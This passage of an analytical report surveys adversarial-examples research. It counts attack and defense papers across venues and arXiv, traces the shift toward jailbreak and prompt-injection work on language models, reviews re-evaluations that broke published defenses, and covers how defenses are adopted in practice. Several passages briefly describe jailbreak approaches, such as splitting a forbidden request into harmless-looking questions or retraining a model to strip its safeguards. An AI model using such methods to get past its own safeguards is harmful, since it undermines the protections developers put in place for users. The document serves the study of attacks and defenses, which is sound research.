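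Two other studies allow a check on these figures. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from the four leading security conferences. Only 24 consider defenses, which leaves 64 attack papers. Akhtar and colleagues looked at more than 400 papers published at six leading vision and machine learning venues over about three years up to 2021. Around 74% of the papers at the machine learning venues dealt with defenses, compared with 40% at the vision venues.

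If 74% of papers are about defenses, at most 26% are about attacks, or 0.35 attack papers per defense paper. If 40% are about defenses, at most 60% are about attacks, or 1.5 per defense paper. The actual ratios may be lower because some of the remaining papers may be about neither.

| Kind of conference | Ratios in Zhang's corpus | Ratio in a separate count |
|---|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security 3.50, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 3.00, NDSS 2.33, CCS 1.95 | 2.7, from Apruzzese and colleagues |
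| Machine learning | ICLR 0.95, ICML 0.84, NeurIPS 0.82 | at most 0.35, from Akhtar and colleagues |
| Computer vision | CVPR 4.64, ICCV 10.00, ECCV 17.00 | at most 1.5, from Akhtar and colleagues |

The direction is the same in every row. Security and vision conferences publish more attack papers, and machine learning conferences publish more defense papers. AAAI, a general AI conference, also has more defense papers in Zhang's data, with a ratio of 0.71.

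For security papers, estimates of the size of the imbalance also agree. This imbalance is the best supported because Apruzzese and colleagues went through the complete proceedings instead of following citations, so surveyors' preferences can't explain their result. But the sample is small enough that counting five of the 64 attack papers as defenses would lower the ratio of attacks to defenses from 2.7 to 2.0. About half of the 88 papers deal with evasion, and the ratio for those alone could be different.

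For machine learning and vision venues, the two sources give different ratios of attack papers to defense papers. The ratios for NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and CVPR in Zhang's corpus are roughly two to three times as high as the upper limits from Akhtar and colleagues, and those for ICCV and ECCV are higher still. The sources also differ on whether attack or defense papers are more common overall. Akhtar and colleagues say that the two kinds of venue published almost equally often on the subject. If each supplied half of the papers, 57% of the total dealt with defenses, and there were at most 0.75 attack papers for each defense paper. In Zhang's corpus, AI venues published 1.12 attack papers for each defense paper.

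The sampling methods probably explain much of this. Akhtar and colleagues selected papers by venue, while Zhang's corpus contains only what the 16 SoK papers cite. Researchers often test black-box attacks on image classifiers and publish them at vision conferences, so the 172 attack papers in the black-box SoK paper probably account for much of the skew toward attacks at CVPR, ICCV and ECCV. Akhtar and colleagues observed that black-box attacks were gaining popularity at vision venues, while adversarial training and certified defenses stood out at machine learning venues. Their figures suggest that the two kinds of venue do differ, but that the SoK corpus exaggerates the lead of attacks in vision.

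The most extreme ratios also rest on very few defense papers. ECCV's ratio of 17.00 is what 17 attack papers and one defense paper would give. Relabeling one of those attack papers as a defense would cut the ratio to 8. ICCV's ratio of 10.00 could likewise mean ten attack papers and one defense paper. CVPR's 4.64 is more reliable, since the smallest counts that produce it are 51 attack papers and 11 defense papers.

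The share of defense papers at these venues may be even higher than Akhtar and colleagues report. If they found all 400 papers by searching titles for "adversarial", "attack" or "defense", they missed papers with titles about "provable robustness" or "certified training", most of which propose defenses.

### Counting on arXiv

No one appears to have published a count of attack and defense papers on arXiv, which would not depend on the papers that survey writers and conference reviewers chose. The closest comes from *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can break published defenses on their own. To find defenses for the test, it crawled nearly all of 612,495 arXiv papers from the preceding ten years. A simple word-based classifier narrowed these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, picked out 1,652 that might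 be about defending against them.

GPT-4o identified 1,652 papers as defenses, or about one in six. The rest include surveys, theory, benchmarks, applications and irrelevant papers as well as attacks, so five attack papers per defense paper is a rough upper limit, assuming that GPT-4o found all the defenses. The developers then checked the 1,652 by hand and kept 211, but they were looking for defenses that had public code and differed from one another, so we can infer little from the drop about how many of GPT-4o's choices were wrong.

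Titles from Waseda University's list, in its version of 1 September 2026, make a rough direct count possible. The sample consists of all papers from July and August 2026 with a score of 90% or more, plus the August papers with scores of 80 to 89%. The labels follow this rule:

- A title counts as an attack if it announces a way to make a model fail, a weakness, or a measurement of how models hold up under attack.
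- It counts as a defense if it announces a way to prevent, detect or limit such failures, or to train or certify a more robust model.
- Surveys, benchmarks, explanations, titles that promise both an attack and a defense, and titles that fit neither description count as "other".

"Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems" is thus an attack paper, and "Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks" is a defense paper. The malware paper REPLICANT, whose title includes "evading and hardening", counts as "other". Two papers protect people by defeating classifiers, one that guesses where a picture was taken and another that identifies which websites a person visits. Both count as attacks, following Zhang's treatment of tools against facial recognition.

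| Papers | Attack | Defense | Other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, score of 90% or more | 30 | 17 | 4 | 1.76 |
| August 2026, score of 90% or more | 18 | 15 | 7 | 1.20 |
| August 2026, score of 80–89% | 20 | 14 | 3 | 1.43 |
| Total | 68 | 46 | 14 | 1.48 |

Attack papers outnumber defense papers in all three groups, and the ratio doesn't seem to depend much on the score. But there are only 114 attack and defense papers, so chance could affect the ratio considerably. If they were a random draw from a larger literature, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.1. Chance could also easily explain the difference between July and August.

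The classification rule affects the ratio of attack to defense papers about as much as chance does. Roughly a dozen of the attack titles mention only an evaluation, such as "Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models". Moving these to "other" lowers the ratio to about 1.2. Removing the titles that plainly concern poisoned training data, backdoors, model theft or privacy leaves 58 attack papers and 42 defense papers, or 1.38 to 1. Titles can also mislead, since a paper whose title names an attack may be mostly about a defense.

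Defense papers make up 36% of this sample, more than twice the share GPT-4o found in the older arXiv papers. The mix may have changed, since several of the 2026 defenses protect language models, but the two shares were measured too differently to compare over time. GPT-4o looked specifically for defenses against adversarial examples, while this sample includes defenses against anything on the list.

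## Did the growth stop after 2022, or move to language models?

Language models are now the most common target on Waseda University's list, with about twice as many papers as image and sensor models in August 2026. Papers on image models seem to appear at roughly their 2019 to 2021 rate, so most of the growth since then has come from language models. Whether the field kept growing therefore depends on whether attacks on language models count as adversarial examples.

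### Two readings

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and language models soon became an obvious target for attacks. Work on image classifiers may have leveled off by then and researchers switched to language models, or the image work may have continued while the new work added to it. The number of image papers published each month should have fallen if researchers switched and stayed about the same otherwise. Image papers' share of the total can't be used to tell which happened, because it would fall either way. If image papers stayed at 60 a month while the total rose from 90 to 230, their share would still drop from 67% to 26%.

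Rando, Zhang, Carlini and a fourth researcher write in *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that the field's focus has shifted to language models and other generative models. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, and other experienced researchers still work on the earlier problems. Biggio and Roli, for example, co-wrote a July 2026 paper on minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools a model.

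### A flat line for tabular data

The clearest yearly series comes from research on tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that the number of attack papers rose until 2021 and then stabilized, and they suggest that growing interest in generative AI may have drawn researchers away. They date each paper by its first preprint. The series looks different when papers are dated by formal publication, using the years given in their appendix.

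| Year | Papers by first preprint | Papers by formal publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 5 | 4 |
| 2020 | 7 | 6 |
| 2021 | 12 | 11 |
| 2022 | 8 | 8 |
| 2023 | 11 | 13 |
| 2024 | 9 | 11 |

Counted by formal publication date, the number of papers peaks in 2023 instead of 2021. The 2021 peak in preprints depends on a single doubtful entry, a paper with a preprint date of 2021 and a publication date of 2020. Moving it to 2020 would leave 2021 and 2023 tied at 11. Both series show that the rapid growth ended around 2021, but about ten papers a year are too few to distinguish a small decline from chance.

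The review's method may also hide some recent growth. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched the databases in February and March 2025, when some papers from late 2024 may not have been indexed yet. They found many other papers by following citations, which works better for older papers because more people have had time to cite them.

No similar series seems to cover image attacks after 2021. Akhtar and colleagues' survey ends in 2021, and Zhang's counts are incomplete for recent years. The series on tabular data is therefore the best direct evidence of leveling off, but it covers a small specialty.

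### What the August 2026 papers attack

The titles on Waseda University's list give a rough picture of the present. The following is a hand count by title of all 226 papers from August 2026, with this sorting rule:

- Poisoned training data, backdoors and federated learning form one group, whatever kind of model is involved.
- The language group covers language models, models that combine language with pictures or robot actions, image and video generators that take written prompts, and agents, which are programs that let a language model act, for example by opening web pages. Planting false documents where a finished model will look them up also counts here.
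- The image group covers models that process pictures, video or other sensor data. It includes 14 titles that name no target, since image classifiers are the usual test case.
- Everything else is "other", including malware, network traffic, finance and irrelevant papers.

| Target | Papers | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models and agents | 106 | 47% | "Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks" |
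| Image and sensor models | 50 | 22% | "Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modeling" |
| Poisoning, backdoors and federated learning | 29 | 13% | "Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift" |
| Other | 41 | 18% | "FraudBench: Protocol-Sensitive Benchmarking of Adversarial Robustness for Financial Risk Assessment" |

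A second pass through the titles with the same rule gave counts of 101, 50, 30 and 45, so borderline cases can change a group's count by about five papers, too few to remove the language group's lead.

Someone who counted only the papers that the classifier scored at 90% or more would conclude that images still dominate, since 23 of those 40 papers are about images and only eight about language models. Of the 97 papers scored below 60%, 11 are about images and 51 about language models. Image papers probably score higher because the vocabulary of image attacks has changed less than that of attacks on agents since the end of the classifier's training data.

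Weighting the papers by their scores makes little difference to the overall shares. If the scores are well calibrated, and papers on each subject have the average score of their band, about 67 of the month's estimated 152 relevant papers (44%) are about language models and about 39 (26%) are about images.

### Did image papers become fewer?

No one seems to have published the same count for a month between 2019 and 2021, which would be the best comparison, but two earlier figures give a rough estimate. The lists grew by about 1,100 papers a year between August 2019 and mid-2021, or 92 a month, and Apruzzese and colleagues found that 63% of the security papers from 2019 to 2021 used images. If the same share applied to the lists, they gained about 58 image papers a month. August 2026 had 50 image papers. Adding the 11 papers on models that combine vision with language or robot actions brings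 the total to 61, and attackers fool many of those models through the picture.

On these figures, image work has stayed about level, which favors the view that the growth moved to language models. But the estimate depends on the 63% share, which comes from security conferences. The share may have been higher on arXiv, where computer vision researchers post heavily. If it was 80%, there were 73 image papers a month, and August's 50 would be a drop of almost a third.

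August 2026 was also a weak month for the kind of paper that the classifier recognizes best. Among papers that scored 90% or more, image papers made up 58% in August but only about 35% (18 of 51) in July. At those rates, the 82 papers that scored this high in October 2025 would include between 29 and 47 image papers, compared with 23 in August. Image output was therefore probably higher in the autumn of 2025 than in August 2026.

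Image papers could still have climbed to 100 a month in 2022 or 2023 and fallen since, which would support the first reading. Counting the titles for every year on Carlini's list would settle the question.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection papers

Twelve of the August titles contain "jailbreak" and another 11 contain "prompt injection". These 23 titles make up 10% of the list and about a fifth of the language group.

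These 23 papers are a minimum, because many titles describe similar attacks in other words, such as "Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets" and "MobileWorldSafety: Benchmarking GUI Agent Safety Against Environmental Injection Attacks in Android Apps". The classifier probably misses other papers. None of the 23 scores 90% or more, and eight score 50% or less, close to the 40% cutoff. If the scores of jailbreak and prompt injection papers are generally spread this way, a fair number should fall just below the cutoff.

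A yearly series for 2023 to 2026 doesn't seem to be available. Searching arXiv for the two terms would be a simple way to make one, but it would exaggerate the early growth because it would miss some of the first papers, written before researchers had settled on these names.

### Where the citations went

TU Berlin's *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers* is the age-adjusted version of Konrad Rieck's citation ranking. In the final edition, which counts citations up to July 2025, a study of jailbreak prompts shared online ranked first, Carlini and Wagner's attack second, and MASTERKEY, a method of generating jailbreaks automatically, third. A paper on prompt injection ranked 40th, and SneakyPrompt, on jailbreaking image generators, ranked 46th. All of these papers except Carlini and Wagner's appeared at 2024 conferences.

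Comparison with an earlier edition of *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers*, with counts up to February 2025, shows how fast the citations were growing.

| Paper | Final rank | Earlier count | Later count | Growth | New citations a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" (2024), jailbreaks | 1 | 372 (January) | 699 (July) | 88% | 55 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack (2017) | 2 | 10,260 (December) | 11,403 (June) | 11% | 191 |
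| MASTERKEY (2024), jailbreaks | 3 | 122 (February) | 397 (June) | 225% | 69 |
| "The Limitations of Deep Learning" (2016) | 12 | 5,120 (December) | 5,452 (July) | 6% | 47 |
| "Practical Black-Box Attacks" (2017) | 13 | 4,414 (January) | 4,725 (July) | 7% | 52 |
| SneakyPrompt (2024), jailbreaks | 46 | 67 (January) | 143 (July) | 113% | 13 |

Citations to the three jailbreak papers were growing much faster in percentage terms, and the top two were already gaining more citations per month than most of the older papers. But in mid-2025 the three older attack papers were still gaining about 290 citations a month between them, compared with 136 for the jailbreak papers. That doesn't prove that image research was thriving, since papers on language models also cite the older attacks as background.

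The ranking exaggerates the success of the newest papers in one respect. Its scores imply that the average paper from 2024 had about 7.7 citations by July 2025, so a few hundred citations were enough for a very high score. A paper that circulated as a preprint well before its conference had more time to collect citations than others from the same year. MASTERKEY's count more than tripled in four months, and merged records in Google Scholar may explain some of the increase. The ranking also leaves out the machine learning conferences, where much of the work on jailbreaks appears.

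### Is a jailbreak an adversarial example?

A jailbreak usually has no original input, no limit on the change and no true label, so it doesn't fit the formal definition of an adversarial example. Rando and colleagues explain that the limit makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the model should change its answer, so researchers require the altered picture to stay close to the original. A developer may want a language model never to give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the input, so an attacker can write anything, including a role-play or a very long conversation.

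There is also no true label to compare the answer with, so early studies checked whether it contained certain phrases, and later ones usually use another language model to judge whether it is harmful. Some attackers retrain the model itself to remove its safeguards. This changes the model rather than its input, so it falls outside even the broadest definition of an adversarial example.

A prompt that defeats a model's safety training, however, easily fits Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition. "Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?", a 2023 paper by Carlini and ten colleagues, uses the phrase "adversarial example inputs" in its abstract for inputs meant to draw harmful content from a language model. An online bibliography, the *‘adversarial examples’ directory*, lists "Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs" along with a paper on fooling image classifiers by rotating pictures.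 Waseda University also calls its collection a list of adversarial example papers. Its classifier gives jailbreak papers scores of up to 89%, which suggests that Carlini had included such papers too.

Some attacks partly fit both definitions. "Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models", from August 2026, appears to describe slightly altering an input, as in the panda example, to get a model to produce forbidden output.

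The next table shows how the August total changes with the definition. The last column compares each total with the average of 92 papers a month between August 2019 and mid-2021.

| Papers counted | August 2026 | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| All listed papers | 226 | 2.5 |
| Without titles that say "jailbreak" | 214 | 2.3 |
| Without titles that say "jailbreak" or "prompt injection" | 203 | 2.2 |
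| Without the language group, except the 11 papers on models that combine vision with language or robot actions | 131 | 1.4 |
| Without the whole language group | 120 | 1.3 |

Excluding only the papers explicitly about jailbreaks barely changes the count. The large drop comes from also excluding the rest of the language group for the same reason, the lack of a limit on the input. This removes slightly too many papers, because some in the group do make small, bounded changes to text. But it also keeps some papers on malware and poisoning that a strict definition would exclude.

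The multiples are probably too high because Carlini removed irrelevant papers from the earlier lists by hand. With the August papers weighted by their scores, the full list is 1.7 times the earlier rate, and the list without the language group is 0.9 times. The literature is therefore about as large as it was around 2020 by the narrow definition and at least two-thirds larger by the broad one, but it isn't clear from these figures how much of that growth came after 2022. The lists averaged about 208 new papers a month from mid-2021 to September 2025, so even the unweighted August total is only 9% above that average.

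## Did defenses improve as the papers multiplied?

Defenses for image classifiers improved, but more slowly than the number of papers grew. On a standard test, the best model of 2024 classified 75% of pictures correctly under attack, compared with about 47% for a leading defense of 2018. Most of that gain came from refining one idea, adversarial training. Researchers retested more than thirty other defenses and broke nearly all of them. Whether defenses for language models are getting better is hard to tell.

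### Retesting published defenses

A new defense usually comes with evidence that known attacks fail against it. This can be misleading, because a known attack may need only a small adjustment to succeed. A stricter test is an adaptive attack, designed to beat a particular defense using knowledge of how it works.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) used adaptive attacks on ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defenses, and in 2020 *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, examined thirteen.

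| Re-evaluation | Defenses | How the researchers chose them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | All methods in the first seven papers on detection | All evaded; two still helped on simple images |
| *Obfuscated Gradients*, 2018 | 9 | All ICLR 2018 papers that claimed, without a proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the model | Six broken, one partly broken, two without the flaw the others shared |
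| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | Papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS that illustrated different ideas | All broken, most of them completely |

One of the ten detectors caught 98.5% of the altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average.

The two exceptions from 2018 both used adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' version still classified 47% of the test images correctly, consistent with their claim. A variant classified 15% correctly against perturbations half as large. The other seven defenses made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, much as defensive distillation had done.

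Developers tested their defenses more carefully after 2017. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But most of these tests were too weak. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini says he expected clear progress but found defenses failing in the same way as before.

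Two re-evaluations from 2024 had similar results. The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy included a defense called Sabre. Its developers tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color pictures of ten kinds of objects, and reported that attacks succeeded 11% of the time. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found an error in the test code and reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to 0%. The developers revised the code three times, and he broke each new version.

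The other defense, "Ensemble everything everywhere", had done well against AutoAttack, the standard series of attacks. It kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred kinds of objects. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. The attack in an earlier version of the paper had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. One of the defense's developers found it, and the corrected attack still broke the defense.

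These results don't prove that nearly all defenses fail. *AutoAdvExBench* reports that later work has shown over thirty published defenses to be ineffective, which is about 2% of the 1,652 possible defense papers that GPT-4o picked out for the benchmark. The thirteen defenses from 2020 weren't a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues looked for variety and took only papers that reviewers had accepted. Even if the sample had been random, the result would be compatible with up to a fifth of all defenses being sound. On the other hand, the 1,652 papers don't all contain separate ideas, since dozens of them propose versions of adversarial training that differ only in training details.

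Most of the remaining defenses would be hard to check. The benchmark's developers could run the code from only 46 of the 211 defense papers they kept, after a few hours' work on each. Outdated software and missing instructions caused most of the failures.

The re-evaluations also aren't independent of one another, because Carlini wrote or co-wrote all five. But anyone can easily verify their results by running the model on the altered pictures and counting its mistakes. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defenses from 2020 agreed that the attacks worked, and the developers of the thirteenth didn't reply.

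### A rising score on CIFAR-10

The clearest evidence of progress comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image within a fixed budget. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analyzed the 98 models from 2018 to 2024 that the leaderboard lists for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The best has a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

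Three earlier results give a rough timeline. Madry and colleagues' method scored 47% in the 2018 re-evaluation, at nearly the same budget. RobustBench lists 59.53% for a model from 2019, and *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% for one from 2023. The table compares these gains with the approximate number of papers added each year to the arXiv lists kept by Carlini and others.

| Period | Robust accuracy | Gain per year, in points | Yearly fall in errors under attack | New papers a year |
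|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2019 | 47.0% to 59.5% | 12.5 | 24% | 365 or more |
| 2019 to 2023 | 59.5% to 70.7% | 2.8 | 8% | about 1,800 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 70.7% to 75.3% | 4.6 | 16% | about 2,500 |

Robust accuracy rose by 28 points over the six years, an average of 4.7 points a year. It rose fastest at the start, when there were the fewest papers. From 2019 to 2024, the lists grew by roughly 600 papers for each point gained, compared with about 30 in the year before.

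That comparison makes the later papers look worse than they were. Most of them weren't attempts to raise this score, and the leaderboard gained only 98 models in seven years. Improvement also gets harder as a model approaches its limit. A model can't be expected to do better under attack than on unaltered pictures, and the best one classifies 93.6% of those correctly. Progress still continued in the last year of the table, when errors under attack fell by 16%.

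The yearly figures are approximate. The models from 2019 and 2023 may not have been the best of their years, and the 2018 figure comes from a different attack. AutoAttack would probably have given a lower 2018 figure, making the gain slightly larger. Part of the gain came from more data. Some leaderboard models trained on 10 million or even 100 million synthetic images, although CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images.

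AutoAttack can overstate robust accuracy, as it did for "Ensemble everything everywhere". The overstatement is probably much smaller for the leading models, because they use adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training the notable exception among defenses without a proof of robustness, nearly all of which were eventually broken.

The average model is far less robust than the best one. Bunzel's 98 models have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%, lower than the 2019 model's score. The record could therefore rise while many new defenses added little. RobustBench notes that it is often unclear which approaches work, despite more than 3,000 papers on the subject.

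Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, a drawback that papers rarely report. The most robust model gets 6.4% of these pictures wrong, about thirteen times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model. Bunzel found that the 98 models were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary model. Comparing each with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design reduces the gap to 7.6 points, so about a third of the original gap comes from the choice of network rather than the defense. The gap has narrowed over time.

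### Defenses with a proof

A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a certain distance can alter the model's answer. Later attacks can't break it within that distance unless the proof or the code contains a mistake. In randomized smoothing, the model classifies many copies of a picture, often about a thousand, each with different random noise, and the most common answer wins. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability p of more than one half, the answer can't change within a straight-line distance of

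R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the program has to estimate p from a limited number of copies.

A distance of 0.64 is small compared with RobustBench's budget. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and shifting each of them by 8/255 moves the picture a distance of

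(8/255) · √3072 ≈ 1.74.

The guarantee in this example covers a shift of just under 3/255 in every number at once. Classifying a thousand copies of each picture also takes about a thousand times as much computation as classifying one.

Certified defenses have nevertheless made progress on large photographs, which had seemed out of reach. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, a 2022 talk, Carlini calls certified robustness on ImageNet the result that surprised him most. His slides suggest that a single diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise, did better than six years of work on robust networks. If so, some of the improvement came from general advances in AI rather than the growing literature on defenses.

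According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training becomes harder to apply as models grow and doesn't carry over well to kinds of attack it wasn't designed for. It concludes that no defense yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for the systems now in use, which process both text and images.

### Measuring progress for language models

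With image classifiers, researchers can at least agree on a limit to how much an attacker can change an image, then count the classifier's mistakes. Rando and colleagues argue that this is no longer possible for language models, where problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their title goes further and claims that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress".

The problems are hard to define largely because there is no set limit on the input and no single right answer. They are harder to solve because researchers have no efficient way to find the strongest attack. On image classifiers, programs that follow the gradient find better attacks than people do. But text consists of separate units that can't change by a tiny amount, and people still find better attacks on language models than programs do. Developers therefore can't test a defense thoroughly just by running a standard program.

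Evaluation has several problems of its own:

- The language models that judge whether an attack worked can be wrong. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one.
- A defense can get a nearly perfect score if it filters answers in the same way as the judge, even if both overlook the same harmful ones.
- A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so a test also has to measure how helpful the model remains.
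- Companies change their models without announcing it, which can make a result impossible to repeat.

Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties of this kind and check six research areas for them. Poisoning has all seven, jailbreaks and prompt injection have six each, and membership inference has three.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve recent defenses for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The papers introducing most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

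Rando and colleagues also discuss four objections to their view. One, raised by some researchers, is that the problems look harder only because the field has moved from artificial puzzles to real security. Small changes to pictures were always a simplified stand-in for what attackers do. Rando and colleagues reply that simplified problems let researchers measure progress and build on earlier results, and that a field that can't solve them is unlikely to solve harder ones.

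An attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. This weakens another objection, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images because the forbidden answers are the same in every context.

A more practical view is that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have clearly helped protect users, but they worry that outsiders can't test a complicated system whose details are secret.

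Many researchers believe the field is already making progress because newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true of ordinary attacks, but say that resistance to the strongest ones has barely improved. Their position is therefore more moderate than their paper's title suggests. They show that progress against the strongest attacks is hard to measure, which is weaker evidence that defenses have stalled than a measurement showing no progress would be.

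### Did anyone use the defenses?

Companies had adopted little of this research by 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 security papers and gathered five studies of how practitioners dealt with attacks on machine learning.

| Year | Subject of the study | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 28 companies | Most didn't know how to respond to such attacks and worried mainly about poisoning |
| 2021 | Developers of machine learning systems | Many had never thought about securing their models |
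| 2021 | Mobile apps that contain models | 41% did nothing to protect the models |
| 2022 | Developers of machine learning systems | Most lacked the knowledge to secure their systems; a third felt insecure about attacks |
| 2022 | Hundreds of practitioners | Most saw no reason to take countermeasures |

The study of mobile apps is mainly about preventing people from copying a model, so it contains little about adversarial examples. The other studies suggest that many practitioners either didn't know about the attacks or didn't consider them important.

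Limited resources explain part of this. The head of AI at the security company Sophos asked why his company should give adversarial examples priority when many more common attacks already got past its detectors. Large systems also don't depend on one model. At Facebook, a spammer first has to get past checks for automated behavior, fake accounts and suspicious activity. The classifier that examines the content of a post, the usual target in research papers, is the last of four layers.

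To find out what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages, which imitate the websites of well-known companies to steal passwords. A security company gave them access to the records of its phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these, continuing until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

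The attackers used simple tricks, often more than one on the same page. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On 16 pages they left the name out. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that the attackers calculated gradients to make any of these changes, though they can't rule it out.

In this case, the researchers saw only pages that had made the detector uncertain. An adversarial example that worked perfectly would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would have looked at it. The case therefore shows that simple tricks are common, but we can't conclude from it that sophisticated ones are rare.

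Whether attackers use adversarial examples also depends on how the term is defined. Gilmer and colleagues define it broadly as an input that an attacker designed to make a model fail, which includes a phishing page with a blurred logo. By that definition, attackers regularly used adversarial examples in 2022, but they ignored the mathematics in most of the papers.

In a 2021 phishing competition, contestants had to change ten web pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners used detailed knowledge of how web pages work and needed only 320 queries to the detectors, while a team that probably relied on automation made 9,982. Research papers often measure the effort of an attack in queries, but fewer queries can take more time. The two winners took 42 days, while one person who used 608 queries finished in 12, so the second attack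 might well be less work for a criminal.

All of this evidence is from 2022 or earlier, before chatbots came into wide use. Rando and colleagues describe companies that now increasingly rely on complex systems of safeguards for their language models. Defending models against attacks has evidently become a higher priority for some companies, but this doesn't show that they use the defenses proposed in papers.

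### What researchers learned from the failures

Researchers learned from defenses that failed. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the ten detectors showed that several supposed differences between adversarial examples and natural pictures weren't inherent in adversarial examples. The 2018 re-evaluation identified the flaw that had made seven defenses seem to work, and listed warning signs that researchers can check for before they publish. For example, if a one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps, the longer attack has probably got stuck.

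Researchers have learned more about how to test defenses. Breaking the defenses of 2018 took new techniques, but Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 and Zhang and colleagues in 2024 needed only known ones. In his 2022 talk, Carlini says the field's main achievement is that researchers now know how to evaluate a defense correctly if they try hard enough. He also complains that people keep publishing defenses that undergraduates can break, so not everyone who needs this knowledge has it.

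Ideas from a broken defense may also be useful later. Tramèr and colleagues stress that some of the techniques they defeated might improve robustness in another form. Adversarial training revived an idea that researchers had tried and wrongly dismissed. Zhang and colleagues see uses for "Ensemble everything everywhere" in generating images and in understanding how models work, even though it doesn't stop attacks.

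Low adoption is also only weak evidence that the research was worthless. A company that decides against adversarial training because it would cause too many everyday mistakes is using the results of this research. Companies may also have good reason to deal with easier and more common attacks first, and that can change if attackers run out of easy methods. Some of the papers were never meant for companies and instead investigated why models make mistakes that people don't.

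## What do the numbers show about researchers' incentives?

The figures are consistent with two modest explanations of the surge: experiments on adversarial examples require few resources, and machine learning as a whole grew enormously. They contradict the simplest version of a third, that attacks are easier to publish than defenses everywhere. But incentives affect which papers researchers write and submit as well as which ones reviewers accept, and a count of published papers can't separate these effects.

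The table lists five explanations, which can all be partly true.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap experiments | Researchers crowd onto a few benchmarks | Largely true |
| Attacks are easier to publish | More attack papers in every kind of venue | True at security and vision conferences, false at machine learning conferences |
| General growth of machine learning | A constant share of papers | Roughly true over the whole period, with a rise and a fall |
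| Funding and academic evaluation | Growth differs between countries | True, but other causes would have the same effect |
| An unsolved scientific problem | Interest lasts until someone solves it | Interest fell at ICLR, with the problem still unsolved |

### Cheap experiments and shared rules

Anyone studying adversarial examples can download a standard image dataset, run published attack code and report a score that reviewers recognize. If this convenience attracted researchers, we would expect them to concentrate on the same benchmarks and neglect problems that require private data or special equipment.

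About 80% of the security papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed relied on benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues found that most work on attacks and defenses used models that process images, even at machine learning venues, which cover all kinds of data.

Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, one of the inventors of the fast gradient sign method, criticized this uniformity in 2018. They looked at defense papers that gave security as their motive and found that well over fifty followed the same rules, which allow the attacker only a small change to a randomly chosen input. Gilmer and colleagues called these "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They searched for a real product or system whose attackers would need to make an imperceptible change, and found no compelling example. The usual examples didn't convince them:

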